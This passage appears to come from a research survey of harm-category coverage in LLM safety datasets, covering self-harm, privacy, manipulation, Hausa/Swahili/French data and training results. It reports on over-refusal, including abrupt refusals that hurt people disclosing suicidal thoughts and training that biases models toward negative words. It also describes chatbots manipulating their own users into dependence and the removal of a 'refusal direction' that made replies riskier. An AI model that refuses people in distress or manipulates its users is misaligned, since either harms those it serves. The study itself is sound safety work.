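Even a large harm category can have thin content. Self-harm has few items in BeaverTails and the SORRY-Bench audit but many in some other collections, probably including WildGuardMix. For *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) took 16 benchmarks from the catalogue by Röttger and colleagues, with 54,109 potentially harmful prompts, and kept the 8,019 that clearly belonged to one of five subjects. Suicide and self-harm was the largest, with 2,578 prompts, ahead of substance use (1,998), weapons (1,740), violence (1,377) and sexual crimes (326).

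These figures don't refute the earlier audits, because Barmina and colleagues chose benchmarks partly for their psychological relevance and their five subjects leave out fraud, hacking and hate. Still, there are clearly many self-harm prompts, though the total doesn't separate requests about lethal means from expressions of suicidal thoughts. For training, Barmina and colleagues wrote only 14 replies and reused them across all 8,019 prompts, an average of 573 prompts per reply.

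### Manipulation

Prompts about manipulation usually come from a user who wants to deceive somebody else, for example with a phishing email or a false rumour. The model writes the text or declines, and a judge can assess that single reply. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiagSafe, a benchmark with 84 detailed labels, of which only two, mass manipulation and impersonation, are for manipulation.

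A model can also manipulate the person it is talking to, sometimes without any harmful request. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, argue that single-prompt tests miss such harms. The harm may build up from replies that each look innocent. For example, a companion chatbot might tell the user it missed them. If it does this every time the user mentions seeing friends, the user may begin to withdraw from those friends. Other behaviour appears only after several turns. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that models' claims to have feelings, a self or a relationship with the user mostly appear later in a conversation.

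Longer conversations would not be enough, however. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that existing multi-turn tests mostly assume a user with bad intentions. They also argue that finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish whether it changed the user's decision. Measuring that requires data on people, either from controlled studies, which are expensive, or from surveys combined with real chat logs, which companies rarely share. They suggest that once experiments have linked a behaviour to an effect on users, researchers can test for it more cheaply with fixed prompts.

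*HRGuard* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,000 five-turn dialogues about manipulation in relationships. The first turn establishes the relationship, and the later ones ask an AI agent for increasingly practical help. In some dialogues the user is the manipulator, who wants message sequences, advice on timing or ways to hide the manipulation. In others the user is the target, who wants help recognising repeated pressure, documenting it or planning a safe next step. Including both is useful because a model that refused the whole subject would fail the targets. Half of the dialogues are rewordings of the other half, so the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. All of them come from the most difficult part of an earlier collection of scenarios, so they don't represent everyday cases.

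*CogManip* (2026) covers manipulation by the model itself. It uses 13,000 four-turn conversations between 13 LLMs and a simulated user, each scored from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies. People annotated 300 of the conversations. A "Manipulation Resistance Index", from 0 to 1, measures how well the simulated user kept its independent judgement. Because that user is a language model playing a person, the index is a weak substitute for the evidence about real users that Ibrahim and colleagues want. Four turns are also very few compared with the weeks or months over which someone might come to depend on a companion chatbot.

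### Privacy

Most privacy prompts ask for obviously private information, such as an actor's home address. DiagSafe's privacy labels mostly cover types of information (identity, contact and financial details, and sensitive data), along with surveillance and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them).

Whether a disclosure is wrong often depends on who is telling whom. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) summarises the theory of contextual integrity, which describes every flow of information by the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, and the terms on which it is shared. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. A doctor who sends a patient's diagnosis to a specialist respects those norms, but one who sends it to the patient's employer does not.

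A list of isolated prompts can't represent privacy harms. "What is Dana's diagnosis?" has no clear harm category until we know who is asking, how the model learned the answer and what Dana agreed to. Each item therefore needs a scenario, and in some scenarios the model should disclose the information. Removing names from the data doesn't solve the privacy problem, because models can infer personal attributes from other text.

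Several benchmarks now contain such scenarios, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews the main ones. ConfAIde tests whether models respect the norms that apply to information from a conversation, and in its tests models frequently revealed information that the context forbids sharing. PrivacyLens extends the test to the actions of AI agents. GoldCoin's cases are generated from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. PrivaCI-Bench uses information flows from real court decisions, so each label comes from a ruling. CIMemories covers assistants that remember what users told them.

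Court rulings are attractive as labels because people often disagree about what violates privacy. *Say Something Else* (2026) attributes this disagreement to differences in experience and preference, and concludes that fixed filtering rules alone cannot handle privacy. But the law settles only some of these disputes, and would rarely decide whether an assistant may mention a user's job interview to his sister.

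In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations between two LLM actors, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. The holders shared information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also disclosed it to others who had no right to it. A refusal rate would be a poor measure here, because a model that never told anyone anything would get a perfect score. Since both actors were models, the simulation may not reflect how real people try to extract information.

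### Self-harm

The standard self-harm prompt is an explicit request for a method. DiagSafe has seven labels in this area, covering methods, encouragement, glorification, dangerous challenges and the promotion of eating disorders, but none for a person who describes suicidal thoughts without asking for anything.

*Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) notes that earlier detection research focused on overt signals, although many people at risk of suicide express distress through subtle cues. Such cues are hard to label one message at a time. Under the coding guide in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations, "I hate living" does not count as suicidal thinking if it only expresses distress about a situation. A wish not to wake up counts when it occurs with other indirect signs, which a single prompt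 may not contain.

LLMs can generate indirect examples. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes DeepSuiMind, a dataset of LLM-written posts that express suicidal thoughts implicitly. Its makers used psychological frameworks to guide the models and combined manual annotation with automatic checks. The posts are still only imitations of how people hint at suicide.

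A refusal may itself harm users at risk of suicide or self-harm. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) cites research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user compared a chatbot's refusal to losing a friend, and a mental health professional expected that someone already feeling hopeless would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me." *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for this kind of harm. These sources make the harm plausible but don't establish how common it is.

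In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 3,247 social media posts. Of these, 1,504 came from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and the rest came from two collections labelled for self-harm. GPT-5-nano judged whether each reply engaged with the person and checked it for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or affirming a harmful belief.

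Without special instructions, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 19%. Most of the other models almost never refused. Faulty replies were much more common than refusals. On the Reddit posts, 18% to 64% of replies had at least one fault, depending on the model, and the main problem was not paying attention to what the person had written.

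Goel and colleagues then varied the instructions. When they told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more, but their replies did not reliably have fewer faults. A protocol written with clinicians reduced both refusals and faults. It instructed the models to acknowledge the disclosure, check the person's immediate safety and help them find support.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took the average activation for ordinary harmful instructions and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a "refusal direction" d. They left out all instructions about suicide and self-harm, but a post's position along d still helped to predict whether a model would refuse to engage with it. They then removed this direction from two models:

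h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where h is the original activation and u is d scaled to length 1. The two models refused less often, but in several cases their replies became riskier.

This suggests that models partly carry over refusal from ordinary harmful requests to people who disclose distress. Adding more requests for methods to the training data would do little to correct that and might reinforce it. The evidence is limited because the posts were written for other people, not for a chatbot, and because a model judged the faults. There are also dedicated tests of chatbots, such as VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) is a human validation study of VERA-MH.

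### Native-language data in Hausa, Swahili and French

Indirect expressions of distress vary between languages, so translated prompts may miss them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* audits 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. It examines each "slice", meaning one language within one dataset. A dataset that lists 14 languages might contain only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, and a total for the whole dataset would not show this.

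The auditors examined seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice they filled in 31 fields, including how the text was produced, who annotated it, how much the annotators agreed and whether anyone can download it. They compared each paper's account with the data repository and, where possible, the released files. One Hausa slice had 986 items according to its paper but only 300 in the release.

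The table shows the coverage they found. "Native" means that people wrote the text, or researchers collected it, in that language. "Transcreated" means that native speakers adapted a translation to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
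| Extremism | None | Native in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Transcreated only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated only |

Neither Hausa nor Swahili has native data on self-harm or sexual content, and the auditors found no Hausa self-harm data of any kind. Native coverage does not depend only on how well resourced a language is. Swahili has native misinformation data because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has none.

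Conversations are also scarce. The only multi-turn dialogues in Hausa and Swahili within the audit's scope came from one project, which generated them synthetically and machine-translated them. The audit provides little evidence on privacy or manipulation, because neither is among its six categories.

The auditors think they probably missed some Hausa and Swahili resources, because they found datasets through citations and targeted searches. One person assessed each slice, and no native speakers independently checked how the auditors mapped the original labels to the six categories. These weaknesses matter more for borderline entries, such as partial coverage of extremism, than for the finding that the collection has no Hausa self-harm data.

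### Training other than refusal

A defender of refusal datasets could reply that they were never meant to cover contextual privacy or conversations with people in distress, which call for different training. Work on privacy supports this. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about which information is appropriate to share in a given task, using only about 700 synthetic examples with varied contexts and norms. The trained models disclosed substantially less inappropriate information and still performed their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human annotations, so the models had not merely learned the style of the synthetic examples.

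Even then, training may not be enough. *Privacy Conductor* points out that a model trained this way still controls what it discloses. A system called AirGapAgent instead limits the information the model receives, so the model cannot leak what was withheld.

For self-harm, Goel and colleagues got their best result from instructions in the prompt, so it does not show what training would achieve. Barmina and colleagues tried both prompting and fine-tuning with Qwen 3.5 27B. Their ideal reply has a supportive refusal, a short self-help step, a referral to outside help and an encouraging close. On 500 test prompts, a detailed system prompt raised the model's average score from 72 to 92 out of 100. Fine-tuning on the 14 reused replies produced refusals and referrals almost every time, but the answers were less relevant to what the user had written. The method also transferred poorly to subjects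 outside the five categories.

The scoring favours refusal, which is one of its four criteria. This makes sense when someone asks for a weapon or a lethal method, but less sense when someone only says that they want to die, since there is no request to refuse. Barmina and colleagues' reply format and Goel and colleagues' protocol therefore reflect different views of how to respond well to suicidal thoughts.

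The defender is right that adding more refusals would not fill these gaps. But a benchmark whose "privacy" or "self-harm" category contains only requests that a model should refuse covers only part of the subject, and a reader may take a good score as evidence about all of it. Other kinds of training also need varied data, as the fine-tuning on 14 replies illustrates.

### Failure rates in DiagSafe

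Li and colleagues published failure rates for each category in October 2026, using DiagSafe, a set of 3,489 prompts that an LLM generated in English and Chinese. Some prompts are direct requests, some use jailbreaks, and 1,088 hide a harmful aim inside an ordinary-looking task, such as writing an article. Each prompt has its own list of harmful behaviours to check for, usually four or five, along with exemptions such as general safety education. The unsafe rate is the share of replies that show at least one of these behaviours with no exemption. An LLM judged the replies and, on 236 of them, agreed with human annotators 95% of the time.

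The table gives the lowest, median and highest unsafe rates among the 11 main models.

| Category | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deceptive persuasion | 12.5% | 17.9% | 58.8% |
| Privacy violations | 7.4% | 21.8% | 42.8% |
| Suicide, self-harm and dangerous health behaviours | 7.8% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Violent and illegal activities | 9.5% | 25.2% | 48.3% |

Overall, nine of the 11 models had a higher rate for manipulation than for self-harm, with MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the exceptions. On prompts without a disguised aim, all 11 did worse on manipulation. The overall figures partly obscure this because a larger share of the self-harm prompts are disguised, which makes them much harder to handle safely. MiniMax-M3 had a higher rate for manipulation on both kinds of prompt, but a lower rate overall (17.5% against 18.0%).

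The rates are also based on few prompts. The manipulation percentages fit a total of about 80, so one changed reply moves a model's rate by more than one percentage point. A measured rate of 17.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 27%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the differences between the highest and lowest models, but it could explain many of the smaller differences.

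The rates for all three harms describe a narrow kind of failure. The manipulation rate measures how often a model helps a user manipulate the public or impersonate someone, not whether the model manipulates its own users. In the self-harm example that Li and colleagues publish, a bare refusal counts as safe even if it shows no empathy and offers no help. DiagSafe rates usefulness separately from 0 to 3, and such a refusal would get 1. The 11 models had open weights and ran without system prompts or extra safeguards, and all but one ran without extended reasoning, so commercial chatbots could behave differently.

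The rates also do not show that a shortage of training data made models worse at manipulation, because Li and colleagues tested finished models and did not examine their training data. The results for violent and illegal activities fit that explanation poorly. This broad category includes fraud, theft and drugs, which public datasets cover heavily, but all 11 models had a higher unsafe rate for it than for self-harm. Requests about self-harm may be easier to recognise than requests to impersonate someone, which can look much like ordinary writing tasks.

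## Do models behave worse on the harms their training data neglects?

A shortage of examples in one harm category matters for training only if models fail to generalise from the other categories. If models learn refusal separately for each category, a model trained on few malware prompts will often help people write malware. If they learn one general response to harm, examples about theft and hate speech will also teach them to refuse malware requests, and the mix of categories will matter little.

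A model could also learn something in between, or pick up superficial cues, such as the identity terms that led models trained on HH to refuse harmless questions. The evidence so far suggests that models generalise considerably but unevenly. It does not establish that a category's share of the training data causes the unevenness.

### Harms with under 5% of the training data

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, although its main purpose was to improve DPO. It reports how often models gave harmful replies in each category, alongside that category's share of the training data.

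The starting data were 92,840 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and the single-turn conversations in HH. For safety training, DPO needs a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, but most of the pairs did not fit. According to GPT-4o-mini, 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two bad answers. In HH, 87% of the rejected responses were safe, including a refusal to reveal a senator's home address.

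Kumar and colleagues kept the 10,931 pairs that met the requirement and used about 7,400 of them for training. The filter may have changed the mix of harms. GPT-4o-mini judged responses against a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment, so it may have labeled some harmful answers about fraud or finance as safe. The filter would then have dropped those pairs.

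The researchers trained three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used versions without built-in refusals, so that any safe behaviour would come from the new training. They tested the models on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Before this training, the models gave harmful replies to 73–94% of the prompts, depending on the model and test set.

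Standard DPO goes through the training pairs in random order. It also compares the model with a fixed copy of its starting version, called the reference model, and discourages it from drifting too far. Kumar and colleagues' method, Staged-Competence, changes both the order and the reference, in four steps:

1. The untrained model answers every training prompt, and an embedding model encodes its answer and the two responses in the pair. The difficulty score is m = cos(a, s) − cos(a, u), where a is the model's answer, s the safe response and u the unsafe one. Cosine similarity (cos) is higher for texts with more similar meanings, so a high m marks an easy pair, one where the model already leans towards the safe response.
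2. The pairs are sorted from easy to hard and split into three equal groups, and training takes the groups in that order.
3. Within each group, harder pairs become available gradually. At step t of T, the model trains on the easiest fraction c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²), where c₀ is 0.01. It starts with the easiest 1% of the group, has access to half of it after a quarter of the steps, and can use all of it at the end.
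4. After each group, the current model becomes the new reference model.

GPT-4o-mini also sorted the training and test prompts into 11 harm categories and an "other" group. The table lists the categories in order of their share of the training data and combines the three models' harmful replies.

| Category | Training prompts | Harmful replies, standard DPO | Harmful replies, staged method | Test prompts |
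|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 17.3% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% | 24.8% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| Other, not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% | 4.4% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
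| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% | 3.2% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Seven harm categories each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they made up 14% of the training data but 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the models gave harmful replies to 29.7% of the prompts in these categories and 16.5% of the rest. This is consistent with models behaving worse on harms that are rare in their training data.

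The staged method lowered the rate to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. Kumar and colleagues point out that the thinly covered categories improved more, by 22 percentage points against 12. But the proportional reductions were almost equal, at 75% and 73%, and the rate in the thinly covered categories was still 1.7 times the rate in the others, compared with 1.8 times before. The method made the models safer in both groups, but it's hard to see a special benefit for neglected harms.

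Even standard DPO made the models much safer in the thin categories. Kumar and colleagues don't report the rate of harmful replies per category before training, but the totals set a lower limit for the seven thin categories combined. Averaged over the three models, the untrained versions answered at most about 17% of the prompts safely on any test set. Even if all those safe answers were in the thin categories, more than half of the replies there would have been harmful. Standard DPO therefore cut the rate in these categories by nearly half or more, with only about 1,000 training pairs on all seven and about 150 on malware. The models may have generalised from the other categories, or a few hundred examples may be enough to learn from.

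### What the comparison cannot show about cause

Every method in the experiment used the same data, so no category's share changed. The categories with little data may have had higher rates because they are harder. Requests for political adverts or financial advice are often harmless, so a model has less reason to refuse them than a request for a bomb.

Across ten of the eleven harm categories, those with less training data tended to get more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly. The exception was child sexual abuse, which had the smallest share of the training prompts (0.9%) but got no harmful replies. Including it lowers the correlation to about 0.3, so the pattern is fragile.

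The test prompts differed from the training prompts in more than their subjects. A simple classifier could tell the two apart, scoring between 0.96 and 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The wording or format of malware requests in AdvBench may have caused as much trouble as their rarity in training.

Errors in GPT-4o-mini's judgements are a smaller concern. The judgements matched human labels on 93% of 200 replies, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements GPT-4o-mini had missed a harmful reply. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than reported, but Kumar and colleagues did not check whether the errors were more common in some categories.

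The gap may also be much smaller in models that people use. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the ordinary releases of the three models, which had already had safety training, the models trained with standard DPO gave harmful replies to at most 6.7% of the prompts in any test set. Developers' own data may already cover many of the gaps in public datasets.

### Evidence for a mechanism shared across harms

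Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. These made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, but setting them to zero made the models produce far less harmful content, even under attacks designed to get past refusals. The models kept most of their general abilities but followed ordinary instructions less well.

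To test for a shared mechanism, they identified the parameters that supported one type of harm, removed them, and measured the effect on another type. They left out prompts that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing malware against privacy violations. The effect was strong for almost all pairs of harms. Removing the parameters that supported malware, for example, also substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The malware parameters overlapped considerably with those for physical harm but hardly at all with those for trivia questions.

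Safety training seems to help create this structure. Orgad and colleagues examined successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and found that the harmful-response parameters became easier to separate from the rest as alignment training progressed, especially after preference training. They say they cannot fully distinguish the effects of alignment from those of additional training in general.

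These findings make the general hypothesis more plausible, but they are about how models produce harmful answers, not how they learn to refuse. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks, so recognition, refusal and production are at least partly separate. Goel and colleagues' finding that a refusal direction carried over from other harms to suicidal posts is more relevant here.

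### Evidence for category-specific signals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what is left of a model's representation of a harm after removing the part common to all harms. They studied versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of the 11 categories in CatQA, they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmful prompt was a request for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaced cannabis with heirloom tomatoes.

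From these pairs they computed a direction for each category, using the same subtraction Goel and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. They also computed a general direction from pairs spread over all the categories, removed the part of each category's direction that lay along it, and called the remainder a category residual. They then added each residual to the models' activations while the models processed harmless instructions, and checked whether the models now judged the instructions harmful or refused them.

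The residuals for hate, harassment and violence and for adult content had the largest effect on judgements of harm. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and those for the other five categories had little or none. The order of the categories by this effect was nearly the same in all three models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but their order by effect on refusal was less consistent (0.59 to 0.80). In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of harmless instructions judged harmful by 61 percentage points but caused refusals 1% of the time. The illegal activity residual raised that share by 5 points and caused refusals 7% of the time.

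A model can therefore have a strong internal signal that a request is harmful without refusing it, and the link between that signal and refusal varies by category. This is evidence against a purely general response to harm. But the two kinds of signal interact, since the residuals often strengthened the general harm signal in the model's later layers.

The five categories with weak residuals in Park and colleagues' work were malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, almost the same categories had the most harmful replies after standard DPO, with "unqualified professional advice" in place of financial advice. Adult content and child sexual abuse had just as little training data in that experiment but lower rates of harmful replies, and the matching residuals in Park and colleagues' work were stronger. How clearly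 a model represents a kind of harm may therefore predict the model's failures better than the category's share of the training data. With only 11 categories, the match could be a coincidence. The strength of the residuals may also reflect which harms the developers' earlier safety training covered.

Park and colleagues included only prompt pairs in which the model refused the harmful version and answered the harmless one. Their results therefore describe harms that models already refuse, and provide little evidence about the harmful requests that models answer. They also detected refusals by looking for set phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss refusals worded differently.

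### Adult content: enough data, weak results

A model can remain weak on a harm category even when its training data contains plenty of examples of it. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, tested models on 4,488 prompts from the benchmark SALAD-Bench, 68 in each of 66 detailed categories. All the models began as the same copy of Alpaca-7B. Three were versions of Beaver-7B, whose developers had trained separate models for reward and safety. Another was trained with SACPO, which applies DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety.

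The table shows the percentage of replies that a guard model, MD-Judge, considered safe in four of the 16 broad categories.

| Category | Before alignment | Beaver v1 | Beaver v2 | Beaver v3 | SACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 30% | 54% | 78% | 62% | 56% |
| Privacy infringement | 23% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Persuasion and manipulation | 24% | 85% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Security threats | 29% | 79% | 97% | 96% | 88% |

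All four aligned models scored lowest on adult content among the 16 categories. Llama Guard 3 gave higher scores, from 77% to 94%, but also ranked adult content last for every model. Before alignment, the starting model had scored lower on privacy, manipulation, security threats and illegal activities than on adult content. Beaver v2 had the best score on adult content, but GPT-4 judged it less helpful than the starting model.

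A shortage of data does not explain the weakness on adult content. Tran and colleagues report that adult content in PKU-SafeRLHF is similar to other categories both in its number of examples and in how often the preferred response was safer than the rejected one. They suggest that some categories are harder to align and that categories influence one another. Disagreement about what counts as harm may also have contributed. One test prompt asks how the model feels about being tied up and dominated, and an annotator might not have objected to a reply that stressed trust and consent.

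The results for privacy and manipulation conflict with the common claim that models behave worse on harms their training data neglects. Both categories started with some of the worst scores and ended close to 100% in the later Beaver models. However, the scores do not cover contextual privacy or manipulation of the user.

Tran and colleagues used MD-Judge to find pairs in which the preferred response was much less safe than the rejected one, and removed 577 of 26,872 pairs, about 2%. Models trained in the same way on the cleaned data were significantly safer on adult content. They were also less helpful, much like models with stronger safety training on the original data, so cleaning did not reliably improve the balance between safety and helpfulness.

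Kumar and colleagues' results also suggest that more data can't make up for poor data. They repeated standard DPO on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, about four times as many as in their cleaned dataset. Llama-3-8B then gave harmful replies to 72% of the test prompts on average, compared with about 22% after training on the cleaned data. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 59% and 38%. They suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. The pairs also came from only 4,617 prompts, so limited variety may have contributed. Each BeaverTails result comes from a single training run.

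An audit that counts examples without checking their labels could lead to the wrong remedy, because adding more mislabelled pairs to a small category might make a model less safe in that category.

Tran and colleagues also found evidence that safety training partly teaches models to sound negative whatever the subject. They gave the models prompts made of random words and compared the probabilities of the next word before and after safety training. Words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unfortunately" had become much more likely, even though the prompts had no harmful meaning. The tendency remained after they removed nearly 2,000 training responses that began with such words. This bias would make the models safer on neglected harms but less helpful on ordinary questions. By estimating the bias and correcting for it, the researchers raised one model's helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% while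 keeping its safety high.

### Uneven performance in guard models

Guard models show large gaps between categories. *Poly-Guard* tested 19 of them on more than 100,000 examples derived from the policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. Within a policy area, the standard deviation of F1 scores across risk categories was generally more than ten percentage points. *Poly-Guard* attributes this to certain risks being underrepresented in the guard models' development.

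Successive versions of Llama Guard partly fit that explanation. On Instagram's 23 risk categories, the average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth. The score for misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69, and the score for platform abuse from 0.15 to 0.44. Hate speech, a common category from the start, peaked at 0.78 in the third version and fell to 0.73 in the fourth. But on examples based on the EU's data protection law, F1 fell from 0.64 in Llama Guard 2 to 0.33 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 0.06 in Llama Guard 4.

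*Poly-Guard* did not examine any guard model's training data, so underrepresentation is only an inference. A guard model also follows its developer's list of harms, so it may miss violations of a platform rule that isn't on the list, even if its training data was balanced. Some harms, such as impersonation, may also be harder to detect. Some developers balance the harm categories in their guard data, as in DT-Guard, but *Poly-Guard* does not test whether balancing narrows the gaps.

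### The missing experiment

A controlled test would vary the mix of harm categories while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. Researchers could train the same model on several sets of 10,000 pairs, with self-harm making up 0%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the pairs and the other categories shrinking in proportion, then measure harmful replies in every category. If models learn to refuse each category separately, harmful replies about self-harm should fall steeply as its share grows, whereas if they learn to refuse harmful requests in general, those replies should hardly change. A brief search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

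The closest studies vary something other than the mix of harm categories. *DataRx* (2026) varies how much safety data is mixed into fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Adding a little data from the Aegis safety dataset made the models much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe. With BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share of safety data rose. *DataRx* suggests that a small selection with limited coverage may lead a model to overfit to a few kinds of risk. That would be a reason to care about the mix, but the experiment did not vary it.

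*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes using a fixed harm taxonomy to help select safety examples, and finds refusals particularly effective. It leaves to future work varying the ratios of behaviour types, which are kinds of response rather than harm categories.

Kumar and colleagues trained on a random half of the pairs at each level of difficulty, which reduced the total but should have left the mix of harms about the same. With the staged method, the average harmful rate rose from 4% to 46% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 11% to 12% on Llama-3-8B. Both results come from single runs. They suggest that a test of category shares has to hold the total number of pairs constant and include more than one model. It would also need several training runs for each mix, because chance differences can be large. In three runs of standard DPO on the same data, Qwen3-8B's harmful rate on AdvBench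 had a standard deviation of ten percentage points.

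## What should the mix of categories be compared with?

No experiment has yet shown which mix of harm categories trains the safest model, so an auditor has to choose a reference distribution on other grounds. The main candidates are equal shares, the mix of real user requests, the severity of each harm, the developer's policy or the law, and the categories in which a model currently fails. The same dataset can be balanced by one of these standards and imbalanced by another.

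### Equal shares

The usual reference is an equal share for each category, which Xie and colleagues used for SORRY-Bench. It needs no data about users, and a dataset that follows it measures every category with the same precision.

Comparing the mix with equal shares makes the result depend on the taxonomy, since splitting one harm into three categories gives it three shares instead of one. An overall score based on equal shares also doesn't estimate how often users would encounter harmful replies.

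A benchmark can avoid part of this problem, because its makers can choose the number of prompts and the weight of each category separately. If f_k is a model's failure rate in category k and w_k is the weight that a reference gives the category, the overall failure rate is

F = sum of w_k × f_k,

where the weights add up to 1. A test with equal numbers gives a usable f_k for every category, and each reader can then apply a different set of weights. Training data offers no such second chance, because the mix has already had its effect by the time anyone tests the model.

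### The mix of real requests

Two large collections of conversations show what people ask chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a free website that required no registration. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains slightly more than a million, collected by offering free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. Both teams ran OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, on the messages. It flagged 54,427 of the LMSYS conversations, about 5%, and could put one conversation in several categories.

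| Category | Flagged LMSYS conversations | Share of flagged LMSYS conversations | Share of all WildChat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 33,968 | 62% | 5.93% |
| Harassment | 21,167 | 39% | 0.70% |
| Violence | 9,499 | 17% | 0.79% |
| Hate | 3,591 | 7% | 0.14% |
| Self-harm | 863 | 2% | 0.05% |

Sexual content is the largest category in both collections. This only partly matches *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, which reports that harmful LMSYS prompts concentrate in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. Hate is a small category here, although some harassing messages may fall under hate in the 14 Llama Guard 3 categories that paper used. The five categories in the table do not separate child sexual exploitation from other sexual content, so the counts can't be used to check whether prompts concentrate there.

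The moderation tool also had no category in these counts for fraud, hacking, privacy or manipulation, so the table gives no evidence of how often people ask for help with ordinary crime. Zheng and colleagues found many harmful conversations the tool had missed even within its own categories.

OpenAI's data has a very different mix of categories. To compare refusal training with OpenAI's newer method, Yuan and colleagues took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and sorted them into four categories.

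| Category | What it covers | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | Unlawful activity, including cybercrime and biological or chemical weapons | 67.13% |
| Hate | Hateful or harassing content | 13.65% |
| Sensitive information | Personal data leaks, harmful political influence, defamation | 9.81% |
| Erotic | Harmful sexual content | 9.41% |

Sexual content makes up 62% of the flagged conversations in one collection and about 9% of the prompts in the OpenAI set. Much of the gap must come from the "illicit" category, which the moderation counts lack. The OpenAI figures also describe a test set, not the mix of harmful requests that ChatGPT receives. The set includes harmless and dual-use prompts and has no self-harm category, and the paper does not explain how the team selected prompts as safety-related.

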